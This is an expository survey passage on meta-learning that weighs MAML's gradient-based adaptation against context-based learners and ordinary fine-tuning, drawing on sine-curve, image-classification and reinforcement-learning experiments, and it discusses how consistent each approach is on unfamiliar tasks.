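According to the theorem, one gradient step on a deep enough ReLU network can approximate any continuous, order-independent function of the training set and the test input. The construction in the proof can require enormous depth. Dividing the range from −5 to 5 into cells of width 0.1 gives 100 cells and 10,000 pairs, so the network needs about 10,000 layers. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, there are $2^{784}$ possible inputs before any pairing. Finn and Levine describe the proof as simple but inefficient,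 and they expect that a much more efficient one exists. Their sine network had two hidden layers, so the construction doesn't apply to it.

An experiment also tested whether depth matters in practice. The task was to infer a cubic polynomial from 40 points with one gradient step, using networks with about 40,000 weights arranged in one to five hidden layers. MAML improved with depth. Networks that received the polynomial's coefficients as an extra input, and so had nothing to infer, did not improve with a second hidden layer. The one-layer comparison is weak because a very wide layer trained badly and was replaced with one of 250 units, which has far fewer weights, but the comparison between two and five layers is fair.

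### Which loss functions qualify

The network only learns about the label through the gradient, so the label must be recoverable from the gradient when the prediction is zero. For squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - \hat{y})^2$, that gradient is $-y$, so the condition holds. For cross-entropy it is a constant minus the label vector, which has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, so the label is again easy to read off. (The proof calls the linear map involved invertible, which isn't strictly true because it sends a vector of equal entries to zero. No label has that form, so a single label is still recoverable.)

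Absolute error fails the condition. Its gradient gives only the direction of the error, so labels of 2 and 3 both produce −1 for any prediction below 2. Finn and Levine exclude the hinge loss for the same reason, because its gradient is constant over large ranges. A recurrent learner that takes gradients instead of labels would lose the same information.

### Universality does not favour either side

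The theorem removes an objection to MAML but gives no reason to prefer it, because many architectures have a similar property. *Transformers are Universal In-context Learners* (Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré, 2024) proves that a single transformer of fixed width can approximate any continuous function of a context and a query to a given accuracy, however many tokens the context contains. *Is In-Context Universality Enough?* (Kratsios and Furuya, 2025) proves a similar result for plain feed-forward networks with trainable activation functions. Plain feed-forward networks are not generally thought to rival transformers at in-context learning, so Kratsios and Furuya conclude that the transformer's advantage must come from something else, such as its inductive bias or the stability of its training.

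Inductive bias is a learner's tendency towards certain solutions when the data leave several open. Finn and Levine apply this idea to MAML. Their construction works even if the loss and training data are adversarial and the gradient points the wrong way, which is more than is needed in practice. They argue that when the gradient does point towards improvement, a much simpler network will probably be enough, an advantage that recurrent learners lack. Whether this helps on unfamiliar tasks has to be tested empirically.

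### Sine curves and characters outside the training range

In the sine experiment, Finn and Levine trained on curves with amplitudes from 0.1 to 5 and phases from 0 to π, with five example points per curve. They tested on amplitudes from 5 to 10 and phases from π to 2π. MAML adapted a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, about 11,000 weights, using five inner steps of size 0.001.

Finn and Levine compared MAML with SNAIL, which *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) introduced after earlier work found LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks, poorly suited to few-shot tasks. SNAIL alternates convolutions, which gather information across the sequence of examples, with attention, which picks out particular examples. Finn and Levine group it with recurrent networks, but its attention layers make it closer to a small transformer. For the sine curves, each SNAIL convolution had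 16 channels. Both models trained for 70,000 iterations.

The other experiment used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. In each task, the model gets one image of each of five characters and must classify new images of them. Finn and Levine tested the trained models on characters they had sheared or scaled by increasing amounts. This time they compared MAML with SNAIL and MetaNet, another network that takes in the whole training set. All three used the same four-layer convolutional design to process images. Finn and Levine ran each method with its original code and default settings.

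All the methods performed about equally well within the training range. As the test tasks moved further outside it, MAML did better than the others on both the curves and the characters. Finn and Levine show this in plots and give no numbers in the text, so the size of MAML's advantage is less clear.

Finn explains the intuition behind this in a 2017 talk, *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*. MAML acts as a few-shot learner on familiar tasks and falls back on learning from scratch by gradient descent on completely unfamiliar ones. On related but unfamiliar tasks, its behavior should be somewhere in between.

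### Why taller curves suit gradient descent

Part of the sine result follows from a short calculation. Because MAML's starting network outputs roughly zero, one small gradient step on the squared error of $K$ points gives

$$f(x^*; \theta') \approx \frac{\alpha}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \, \nabla f(x_k; \theta) \cdot \nabla f(x^*; \theta)$$

The labels $y_k$ enter only as multipliers. Doubling them doubles the prediction, and reversing their signs reverses it.

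Both of Finn and Levine's shifts have this form. A curve with amplitude 10 is a curve with amplitude 5 at twice the height. Moving a curve's phase by π turns it upside down, because $\sin(x - \phi - \pi) = -\sin(x - \phi)$. To the extent that the approximation holds, a MAML network that fits the training curves will also fit the shifted ones, with an error that grows in proportion to their height. SNAIL has no such built-in symmetry, and its training labels never exceeded 5.

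The sine result is therefore valid but narrow. Gradient descent generalizes correctly to new tasks that are rescaled versions of old ones, but many unfamiliar tasks are not.

*Model of Models* (Howell, 2026) compared MAML with a hypernetwork, which reads the examples and outputs the weights of a small second network in one pass, with no gradient steps. The training curves had the same range of amplitudes and phases as Finn and Levine's, with ten example points per task. Changing the frequency of the curves, which does not simply rescale their outputs, made both methods fail, though MAML's error was about half as large. Raising the amplitude beyond 5 made MAML's updates diverge, while the hypernetwork got worse gradually. Finn and Levine found the opposite on the same kind of shift.

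The step size may explain the disagreement. The gradient of the squared error grows with the height of the curve. When the height doubles, the part of the change in the network's output that is proportional to $\alpha$ doubles, but the part proportional to $\alpha^2$ quadruples because the error enters it twice. A step that is safe at amplitude 5 can therefore overshoot at amplitude 10. Finn and Levine's step of 0.001 was small enough to keep the $\alpha^2$ part small. If this is right, MAML's advantage on taller curves depends on a setting that nobody can tune on the unfamiliar tasks beforehand.

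*Learning to Forget for Meta-Learning* (2019) addresses a different problem with MAML, whose single starting point has to be a compromise between conflicting tasks. The paper's method, L2F, shrinks each layer of the starting weights before the inner loop by an amount that depends on the new task. In one test, the models were trained on sine curves with amplitudes of 0.1 to 3, frequencies of 0.8 to 1 and phases of 0 to π/2, then tested on curves with amplitudes of 3 to 5, frequencies of 1 to 1.2 and phases of π/2 to π. L2F fitted the test curves better than plain MAML. This shows that MAML's starting point can be improved for unfamiliar tasks, but the test included no context-based learner, so it doesn't show how either method compares with SNAIL.

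Finn and colleagues also tested input shift within a sine-curve task by placing all the example points in one half of the input range and evaluating MAML on the other half. MAML still recovered the amplitude and phase there, so it had learned that the curves are periodic.

### One hundred steps after training for five

MAML's outer loop optimises the starting weights for a fixed number of inner steps, so further steps could have made the fit worse. A network of 11,000 weights could easily memorise five examples and predict badly between them.

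Finn and Levine found that a MAML model trained on sine curves with five inner gradient steps kept improving when given more steps, particularly on tasks outside the training range. They compared it with a network trained without meta-learning, which received a description of each task as an extra input. That network easily overfitted when they fine-tuned it on unfamiliar curves.

The Omniglot version used 20 characters with one image of each. The MAML model was trained with five inner steps, and its accuracy on new images had not dropped after 100 steps. A network with random starting weights also learned to classify the 20 training images perfectly, but did very badly on new ones. In a smaller version with five characters, a model trained with only one inner step also showed no overfitting after 100 steps.

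Many settings of the weights classify 20 images perfectly, and the initial weights determine which one gradient descent reaches. MAML's initial weights lead to one that also works on new images. The stability over the later steps is probably less remarkable, because cross-entropy gradients shrink once the network classifies all the training images confidently, so the weights hardly move. Random weights are also an easy baseline to beat. The Omniglot test did not include a network pretrained on the other characters in the ordinary way, which is what most people would use instead of MAML.

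Levine (2018) used this to argue more broadly, in a set of slides, that nothing more can be done if a recurrent meta-learner does badly on a task, whereas with MAML one can keep taking gradient steps. This is the practical appeal of consistency, but the slides overstate the contrast. One can also take gradient steps on a recurrent learner's weights, although its training did not prepare it for them. Extra steps on the same five points add no information, so they help only if the first steps did not use all the information in those points.

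### What training finds

The context-based learners in these experiments were small, predated GPT-3, and were each trained on a single narrow family of tasks. Training only on sine curves with amplitudes up to 5 does not push a network to learn what to do at 10. GPT-3's pretraining text contained an enormous variety of tasks, so Finn and Levine's result doesn't directly apply to it. The result is better evidence about learners trained on narrow sets of tasks.

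Even within the training range, whether the methods tie depends on the networks and how carefully they are tuned. Huisman, Moerland and colleagues (*Are LSTMs Good Few-Shot Learners?*, 2023) tuned both MAML and an LSTM on the standard sine task. They changed the LSTM to average over the examples, so that their order no longer mattered. They also built OP-LSTM, in which an LSTM learns the rule for updating the weights of a second network. The table gives the mean squared error on new curves from the training range.

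| Method | Weights | 5 examples | 10 examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 17,018 | 0.18 | 0.033 | 0.005 |
| LSTM | 20,201 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| OP-LSTM | 18,107 | 0.11 | 0.008 | 0.003 |

With five examples, the LSTM's error was less than a quarter of MAML's, but with 20, MAML's was slightly lower. Howell found a much larger gap with ten examples, where MAML's error was 0.171 and the hypernetwork's was 0.005 after both trained on the same number of tasks. MAML's error with ten examples was about five times as high in Howell's experiment as in Huisman and colleagues', which shows how much the implementation matters on this benchmark.

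The ranking reversed on Omniglot, where MAML reached 84.1% accuracy and the LSTM 72.6% with one image of each of five characters, although the LSTM had 13.5 million weights and MAML about 250,000. The LSTM did no better than guessing on photographs. In principle, a large enough LSTM can represent any learning procedure, including MAML's, but training did not produce a good one.

Huisman and colleagues suggest that the problem arises because a plain LSTM has to use the same internal state both to represent the images and to learn. OP-LSTM separates the two jobs and reached 84.3% with 249,000 weights. Its learned updates resemble gradient steps in form, and during training on photographs they became more similar in direction to those of gradient descent.

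## Image recognition in a new domain: MAML against ordinary fine-tuning

When Finn and Levine tested MAML against context-based networks on sine curves and handwritten characters, MAML performed better on unfamiliar tasks. The reason could be its meta-learned starting weights, or that it takes gradient steps on the new examples. A network pretrained in the ordinary way can take gradient steps too, so comparing it with MAML helps separate these explanations. Researchers have made this comparison mostly in image recognition, training on one kind of picture and testing on another, and ordinary pretraining has usually performed better.

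### From everyday objects to birds

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, trained models on MiniImagenet, which contains photographs of everyday things, and tested them on photographs of birds. In each test task, the model got five photographs of each of five species and had to classify new photographs of those species, so guessing would score 20%.

The ordinary learner trains a network to tell all the training classes apart. For a new task, it replaces the last layer and trains only that layer on the 25 photographs for 100 iterations. This is a narrow form of fine-tuning, since most of the pretrained weights never change. It scored 65.57%, while first-order MAML, with the same 18-layer network, scored 51.34%. Prototypical networks scored 62.02%. They are also meta-learned, but they take no gradient steps at test time and instead assign each image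 to the class whose average features are nearest.

MAML does much better without the shift. When Chen and colleagues used a four-layer network and took both the training and the test species from the bird collection, MAML beat the ordinary learner by 75.75% to 64.16%. On MiniImagenet itself the two were about equal, at 62.71% and 62.53%. Meta-learning had led in earlier comparisons partly because the ordinary learner was trained without randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the images, and it reached only 54.50% without those steps.

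MAML also did badly on the birds because it took only a few gradient steps on each new task, and its meta-learned starting point did not make up for this. When Chen and colleagues ran it for 100 steps per task, as many as ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy on the birds rose markedly.

### Crops, satellites, skin lesions and X-rays

Bird images are still ordinary photographs of objects. *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Guo, Codella and colleagues, 2019) trained on MiniImagenet and tested on four kinds of image that look progressively less like it. The table gives percentage accuracy with five classes and five examples of each. The last column shows the accuracy of a classifier trained on the outputs of a network with random weights.

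| Test images | MAML | New classifier on frozen pretrained features | All pretrained layers fine-tuned | New classifier on random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased crops | 78.05 | 87.48 | 89.25 | 69.68 |
| Satellite photographs | 71.70 | 75.69 | 79.08 | 58.00 |
| Skin lesions | 40.13 | 43.56 | 48.11 | 37.91 |
| Chest X-rays | 23.48 | 25.35 | 25.97 | 21.80 |

Guo and colleagues report that meta-learning methods trailed fine-tuning by 12.8 points on average, but MAML's gap was about half that. Over the eight settings it completed, with 5 and 20 examples per class, MAML averaged 58.1% and full fine-tuning 64.5%. MAML ran out of memory with 50 examples per class, and its published average of 38.75% counts those missing results as zeros. Guo and colleagues also found that some meta-learners did worse than random weights, but MAML did better than random weights in all eight settings.

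The table also shows that fine-tuning every layer beat training a new classifier on frozen features by about 4.5 points on skin lesions with five examples per class, and by 9 points with 50. On the X-rays it made almost no difference. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned every layer, the first layer changed the most, which they took as a sign that the early layers need adjusting in a new domain. But fine-tuning only the last pretrained layer and the new classifier did just as well on average (67.41% against 67.23%), so changing the early layers helped little.

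*LibFewShot* (2021), a software library for comparing such methods, reports a milder version of the same result. In its tests across six shifts between sets of natural photographs, ordinary pretraining mostly did somewhat better than meta-learning, especially in the shift from MiniImagenet to cars.

### Why a meta-learned start can transfer badly

Ordinary pretraining trains a single set of weights to separate all the training classes. MAML's outer loop ignores the loss before adaptation, so it does less to make features useful without adaptation. Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn (2023), in *Understanding Transfer Learning and Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Techniques*, tested whether this makes MAML's features poorer. They froze each trained network and used plenty of data to train a new last layer to tell all the test classes apart at once. The ordinarily pretrained network scored highest in every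 case, across three network sizes.

This supports the idea that pretraining learns more varied features, but it is weaker evidence that this variety explains the few-shot results. MAML's few-shot accuracy correlated negatively with feature quality when the shift was from MiniImagenet to birds (−0.85) and positively when it was from birds to MiniImagenet (+0.90). Each correlation is based on only three network designs, and Huisman and colleagues warn against reading much into them.

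They found clearer signs that MAML specialises to its training conditions. It did worse on tasks with one example per class when it had been trained on tasks with more, and it lost accuracy when they replaced its learned last layer with a random one.

### Which layers MAML changes

MAML's inner loop updates every weight, but it may hardly change most of them. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) measured the change separately for the last layer (the head) and all the layers before it (the body). The head has to change because its first output may stand for dogs in one task and aeroplanes in the next.

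"Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?" trained MAML on MiniImagenet as usual, with a four-layer body. At test time it froze the first layer during the inner loop, then the first two, and so on. With the whole body frozen, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five.

Next, they used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to compare each layer's activations on the same images before and after the inner loop. CCA finds a weighted sum of neurons in each version of a layer such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the images, repeats this for further pairs, and averages the correlations. Identical layers score 1. The body's layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5. CCA cannot detect a change that a linear transformation would undo, so a high score could hide a real change. But the freezing test measures accuracy directly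 and supports the same conclusion.

Raghu and colleagues then applied this finding to training with ANIL (almost no inner loop), a method that adapts only the head, both in training and at test time. On MiniImagenet it scored 46.7% with one example per class and 61.5% with five, close to MAML, and on Omniglot it scored slightly higher than MAML. It ran 1.7 times as fast as MAML in training and 4.1 times as fast at test time. When they discarded the head after training and labeled each image by its similarity to the examples, accuracy on MiniImagenet was 48.0% with one example per class and 62.2% with five, with no gradient steps on the new task.

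On MiniImagenet, the benefit comes mostly from the meta-learned features. Features from ordinary training on all 64 classes did worse under the same similarity rule, at 39.7% and 54.4%. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found a tie between meta-learning and ordinary training, probably because they trained a classifier on the ordinary features instead of relying on similarity alone.

All these tests used new classes from the same collection as the training classes, and Raghu and colleagues note that they mainly studied Omniglot and MiniImagenet. A new head can only recombine what the body outputs. If the body learned to ignore the fine texture that separates two skin lesions because everyday objects did not require it, no head can recover that texture. The growing benefit of unfreezing layers on Guo and colleagues' skin lesion images is consistent with this, although that network had ordinary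 pretraining.

### Adapting the body instead of the head

Oh, Yoo and colleagues replied by reversing ANIL. Their method, which Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020) presented in *BOIL*, adapts the body and freezes the head. If $\theta_b$ are the body's weights and $\theta_h$ the head's, one inner step is

$$\theta_b' = \theta_b - \alpha_b \nabla_{\theta_b} L(D, \theta), \qquad \theta_h' = \theta_h - \alpha_h \nabla_{\theta_h} L(D, \theta)$$

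MAML uses the same step size for both, ANIL sets $\alpha_b = 0$, and BOIL sets $\alpha_h = 0$. The frozen head forces the features to move. For an image with features $z$ and correct class $y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_z L = \sum_c p_c\, w_c - w_y$$

where $w_c$ is the head's weight vector for class $c$ and $p_c$ the probability the network gives that class. Gradient descent on the body therefore pushes the features towards the fixed vector for the right class and away from the others. In MAML the head can move to meet the features instead.

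The table gives the accuracy with five classes and five examples of each, using a four-layer network.

| Training images → test images | MAML | ANIL (head only) | BOIL (body only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniImagenet → birds | 53.09 | 55.82 | 60.92 |
| MiniImagenet → cars | 44.56 | 46.55 | 50.64 |
| Cars → birds | 32.18 | 37.99 | 45.91 |
| Cars → MiniImagenet | 30.64 | 35.38 | 44.51 |

Adapting the whole network gave the worst results of the three choices, and meta-training it to adapt only the body gave the best. Oh and colleagues concede that their settings, with a single large inner step, suit BOIL better than its rivals, but they say it still performs best when each method has its own best settings. BOIL is also sensitive to the head's learning rate. Letting the head learn at a tenth of the body's rate cut accuracy on MiniImagenet from 66.45% to 38.81%. The comparison doesn't include ordinary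 fine-tuning, so it shows how to improve MAML under shift but not that meta-learning has caught up with fine-tuning.

Changing the update rule may help less. Huisman (2021), in *Revisiting Learned Optimizers in Few-Shot Settings*, replaced plain gradient descent with a small learned network and beat MAML by at least one percentage point on harder image tests, including one with a task shift.

Whether MAML reuses its features also depends on its training tasks. Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021), in *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, constructed regression tasks whose target functions differed mostly in the part the body has to compute. MAML's body changed far more on these tasks than on MiniImagenet. Taking 32 inner steps instead of one changed neither the features nor the error, so the result doesn't show that changing the features further would help.

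Choosing between MAML and fine-tuning means choosing both how to train the starting weights and how to adapt them. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*, found that researchers can study and design the two completely independently. For example, they can adapt meta-learned weights by training a new head for 100 steps, or adapt ordinarily trained weights by updating every layer.

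### Image learners that take no gradient steps

More recent work starts from much stronger pretrained networks, and some of it takes no gradient steps on the new task. *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner, ICML 2026) presents TAIL, a transformer that processes the labelled examples together with the unlabelled images and classifies those images in one pass. A large, frozen pretrained network first converts each image into a list of numbers, which TAIL takes as input instead of the pixels.

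During training, TAIL places these numbers in random positions for each task, so it can't learn that a particular position signals fur. It also draws the class symbols at random from a large dictionary, so no symbol comes to mean "dog". To succeed, it has to use the relations between the examples.

Woerner and colleagues compared TAIL with CAML, an earlier context-based learner, and with a linear probe, which trains a new classifier on the same frozen features by gradient descent. They trained TAIL and CAML on the same large mixture of image tasks, including some medical ones. The scores are for tasks with five classes and five examples of each.

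| Test images | Linear probe | CAML | TAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 95.17 | 97.55 | 98.51 |
| Blood cells | 68.39 | 80.19 | 84.96 |
| Retinal scans | 49.61 | 46.48 | 50.64 |
| Paintings | 66.21 | 58.72 | 63.03 |
| Chest X-rays | 25.10 | 23.30 | 23.68 |

TAIL wins clearly on birds and blood cells, but loses on paintings and X-rays. SNAIL, which was compared with MAML on the sine curves, scored only 35.36% on the retinal scans. The bird result is weak evidence about performance under shift, because some of the bird classes may overlap with the training classes. It does show how much pretraining has improved, since a new classifier on frozen features scored 65.57% on birds in 2019 and 95.17% here. That gain is much larger than the differences between the methods in the table.

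TAIL also works on text and sound, although it was trained only on images. Given five positive and five negative film reviews, encoded by a text network, it scored 89.62% at classifying reviews, against 89.33% for the linear probe. The text network evidently accounts for most of that accuracy. On music genres TAIL scored 55.33% and the linear probe 38.02%, but choosing the genre with the nearest average features scored 54.74%. A linear probe shouldn't normally trail that rule by 17 points on the same features, so its training settings may have been poor and TAIL's lead over gradient steps may be exaggerated.

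Woerner and colleagues argue that a fixed learning rule such as gradient descent helps when training tasks are scarce but hurts when the new task is very different from them. Finn and Levine argued nearly the opposite, that gradient descent keeps a learner sensible on unfamiliar tasks. The variety of training tasks may explain part of the disagreement, since TAIL trained on a broad mixture and Finn and Levine's context-based learners did not. The TAIL experiments can't settle the disagreement because they include neither MAML nor fine-tuning of the image network itself. Such fine-tuning added up to nine points on the skin lesion images in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

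Accuracy on chest X-rays has hardly changed since 2019. In the 2019 tests, with five examples of each class, MAML scored 23.48% and full fine-tuning scored 25.97%. In 2026, with a far stronger image network, the linear probe scored 25.10% and TAIL scored 23.68%. Guessing gives 20%. Adding examples helped more than changing the method. With 50 examples per class, Guo and colleagues' fine-tuned network reached 35.49%.

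## Consistency, tested on simulated control tasks

Extra labelled examples, which helped most on the chest X-rays, are only useful if the learner can turn them into better answers on a task unlike those it trained on. Consistency is the idealised form of this ability, and Finn defined it formally in 2018. Let $f$ be a learner that takes a task's examples $D$ and a new input $x^*$ and returns a prediction. It is consistent if

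$$\lim_{|D| \to \infty} f(D, x^*) = y^* \quad \text{for every input } x^* \text{ and its true answer } y^*$$

The task may be unlike any in training, and the definition sets no standard for performance with five examples.

Researchers call gradient-based learners consistent partly by convention. On convex problems, where every local minimum of the loss is also a global one, gradient descent reaches the best solution, barring numerical problems. Nobody has proved this for neural networks in general. Finn relies on experiments in which large enough networks with enough data reached low training error, and concludes that MAML is consistent insofar as gradient descent is. For MAML to be consistent, the network must also be able to represent the true function.

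A frozen context-based learner has no such guarantee. The outer loop shapes its learning rule using only the training tasks, so a million examples of an unfamiliar task may amount to one very long, unfamiliar input.

### A slope of 3

Suppose each task is a line through the origin, $y = wx$, and the true slope is 3. A gradient learner starts at $w = 1$ with the example $(1, 3)$ and a step size of 0.5. The gradient of half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$, at this example is $w - 3$, so each step halves the distance to 3, and the slope goes from 1 to 2, 2.5, 2.75 and so on.

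Suppose an in-context learner trained only on slopes between 0 and 2 and learned that range perfectly as a prior (the probabilities it gives to slopes before seeing any data). It combines the prior with the examples by Bayes' rule. The table shows its average slope estimate when every example has $x = 1$ and the noisy labels average 3, with a standard deviation of 1. The last column is for a learner whose training slopes followed a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

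| Examples read | Training slopes between 0 and 2 | Training slopes on a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 2.73 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 2.97 |

The learner with the bounded prior ends with an estimate of 2 no matter how many examples it gets, because that prior gives no probability to higher slopes. The bell-curve prior gives every slope some probability, so enough data can overcome it.

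Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, work through a similar case with a coin. The learner's prior allows only a 30% or a 60% chance of heads, but the coin is fair. After a few tosses the learner's average prediction is close to 50%, but with more tosses it becomes less accurate and more confident, moving towards 60%, the allowed value closer to 50%. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of 60% over 30% are about 800 to 1.

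Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, proves a general result that, under some technical conditions, the ideal Bayesian prediction converges to the distribution in the prior closest to the truth. If the prior is broad enough, that distribution may be very close to it.

Real networks only approximate the ideal calculation, and the approximation is worst where training data were rare. A slope drawn from the bell curve is above 3 in about one task in 740 and above 6 in about one in a billion, so a network may never train on a slope above 6. Müller and colleagues trained a transformer on step functions and found that it matched the ideal prediction on likely data, but did something like copying the nearest example on unlikely data. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) quantifies this difficulty for statistical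 estimation. The number of pretraining samples needed grows with the square of the prior's complexity if the transformer only needs to do well on average, but exponentially if it must do well on one particular population.

Nagler also measured the effect in TabPFN, a transformer that trains on simulated data tables and then classifies the rows of a new table in one pass, with its weights frozen. On 500 simulated datasets, the random part of its error kept shrinking as the tables grew. The systematic part stopped shrinking at about 1,000 examples, roughly the largest table size it was trained on, and never vanished. Nagler attributes this to attention, which always gives some influence to examples far from the row being classified. When he gave the model only the examples nearest to each row, the systematic error continued to fall, but the random error was slightly larger.

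### Goals outside the training range

These arguments concern the limit of unlimited data, which no robot has. Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested whether the label "consistent" predicts anything when the amount of data is large but finite. They worked in reinforcement learning, where an agent collects its own training data by acting and receiving rewards. They point out that deep reinforcement learning algorithms are typically not consistent even in theory, and they use the label for gradient-based methods as a convention.

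They compared three meta-learners. MAML collects some episodes with its starting weights and then takes gradient steps that make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. RL², the context-based learner that Brown and colleagues likened to GPT-3, is a recurrent network that reads its own history of states, actions and rewards. VariBAD is also context-based, but one network learns to predict how the environment behaves and summarises the task, and another chooses actions given that summary.

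In the simplest task, the agent starts at the centre of a circle and must find an unknown goal on its edge. Its reward is minus its distance from the goal. Xiong and colleagues trained it on goals in one quarter of the circle and tested it on goals in another. In a sparse-reward version, the reward is zero unless the agent comes close to the goal. The other tasks use simulated bodies. In one, a two-legged "cheetah" trains on one range of target speeds and must run at another, sometimes backwards. In another, it must run as far as it can in a given direction. In the hardest test, agents transfer between the cheetah and a four-legged "ant", which has more joints and sensors.

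Their consistency score compares three average returns (total rewards) on the new task:

$$c = \frac{R_{\text{adapted}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}{R_{\text{scratch}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}$$

$R_{\text{adapted}}$ is the return of the meta-trained agent after adapting, $R_{\text{untrained}}$ is the return of the same network with random weights, and $R_{\text{scratch}}$ is the return of the random network after ordinary training on the new task for the same number of time steps. If these returns are −36, −100 and −20, the score is 64/80, or 0.8. A score of 1 means that the agent did as well as one trained from scratch, and 0 means that it did no better than an untrained one. Each method has its own baseline because the methods use different networks and training algorithms.

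The table gives the average over all pairs of different training and test ranges, with three random seeds.

| Method | Navigation | Navigation, sparse reward | Cheetah, new speed | Cheetah, speed to direction | Between cheetah and ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², frozen | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², with gradient steps | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
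| VariBAD, frozen | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, with gradient steps | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

MAML adapted well on four of the five tests, and the frozen learners mostly failed. The negative scores on navigation probably come from agents that head for the side where the training goals were and so end up further from the new goal than an untrained agent that stays near the centre.

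The frozen learners adapt within a few episodes, while MAML was given two million time steps on the navigation task, or about 20,000 episodes. The scores therefore measure final performance and are not evidence that MAML adapts to unfamiliar tasks in a few attempts. A score of 0.99 also doesn't show any gain from meta-training, since training from scratch would have done as well by the end.

Any gain would have to be in learning speed. On the cheetah task, Xiong and colleagues found as a rough rule that a meta-trained start adapts faster than a random one when the new running speed is closer to the training speed than to zero. Moving from about 1.5 to 2.5 should help, while moving from −0.5 to 0.5 should hurt. Finn expected a consistent learner to do no worse than one starting from scratch, provided its prior is not completely wrong. That expectation fits the final scores better than the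 learning speeds.

### Where MAML scored zero

MAML's failure on sparse rewards follows from its update rule. Its inner loop uses a policy gradient, which in its basic form is

$$\nabla J \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} R_m \, \nabla \log p(\tau_m)$$

Here $\tau_m$ is the $m$-th episode, $R_m$ its total reward and $p(\tau_m)$ the probability that the agent would produce it. If every reward is zero, the sum is zero. An agent trained on goals to the left kept searching there when the goal was on the right, so it never came near the goal and received only zero rewards. Xiong and colleagues confirmed that the gradient of every weight stayed at exactly zero.

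Finn's definition of consistency assumes that data accumulate, but a reinforcement learner has to collect its own. Here, the meta-learned starting point kept MAML from collecting the only data that would have corrected it. Even with informative rewards, MAML has only the guarantee of the basic policy gradient algorithm. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls that guarantee "rather weak" because a step can make the agent worse.

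The tutorial uses a kitchen robot to illustrate the trade-off between generalising to new tasks and specialising in familiar ones. A gradient-based robot may touch a hot stove several times before it has enough data for a useful update, while a context-based robot can learn never to touch it twice. But if its training included no stoves, the context-based robot is unlikely to learn how to use one.

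### Gradient steps for a context-based learner

Xiong and colleagues then removed the restriction that makes RL² and VariBAD inconsistent by continuing to train all the weights on the new task, while the recurrent networks still processed the history as before. Scores rose on every test. VariBAD matched or beat MAML on four of the five tests and trailed it only on the shift between cheetah and ant. RL² improved less, perhaps because one network has to both infer the task and choose the actions. Huisman and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the plain LSTM's trouble with images.

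On sparse rewards, both context-based learners now did better than MAML, though the scores of 0.42 and 0.29 are still poor. When every reward was zero, VariBAD's environment model and its estimate of future rewards still had errors to learn from. Updating them changed the agent's behaviour more or less at random, so it sometimes moved in the right direction, more by luck than by exploration.

Neither learner had been meta-trained to adapt by gradient descent. Taking gradient steps on the new task seems to matter more than meta-learning the starting point, as in image recognition, where ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning mostly beat MAML. On navigation, however, the context-based learners with gradient steps usually took longer than training from scratch to reach their best performance, and MAML was faster.

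The repair also requires someone to notice that the task is unfamiliar, because a frozen learner is more stable on familiar ones. When Xiong and colleagues applied gradient steps on familiar tasks too, VariBAD's performance dipped in some cases, most clearly with sparse rewards.

The context-based learners did even better when Xiong and colleagues continued meta-training on many tasks from the new range and then tested on further tasks from it. Relative to meta-training from scratch in the new range, VariBAD scored 0.99 on navigation and 1.05 on new cheetah speeds, while MAML scored 0.70 and 0.80. With sparse rewards, VariBAD scored 0.79 and MAML −0.02.

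### The analogy with language models

A prompted language model is a frozen context-based learner, so it has no guarantee of consistency either. Xiong and colleagues' other findings apply to language models only by analogy, because their agents, like the learners in the sine-curve experiments, trained on very narrow sets of tasks.

A prompt also cannot reach the limit in Finn's definition, because it can hold only so many examples. If a model's prior excludes the right answer, adding demonstrations will not help as it did on the bell curve. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) reports this failure in small transformers tested on polynomials with larger coefficients than those in training.

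MAML's failure on sparse rewards has no close parallel in few-shot prompting, because demonstrations include their answers. Consistency is also different from prompt sensitivity, since the in-context learner in the slope example gives the same wrong answer whatever the order of its examples.

### Tests since 2024

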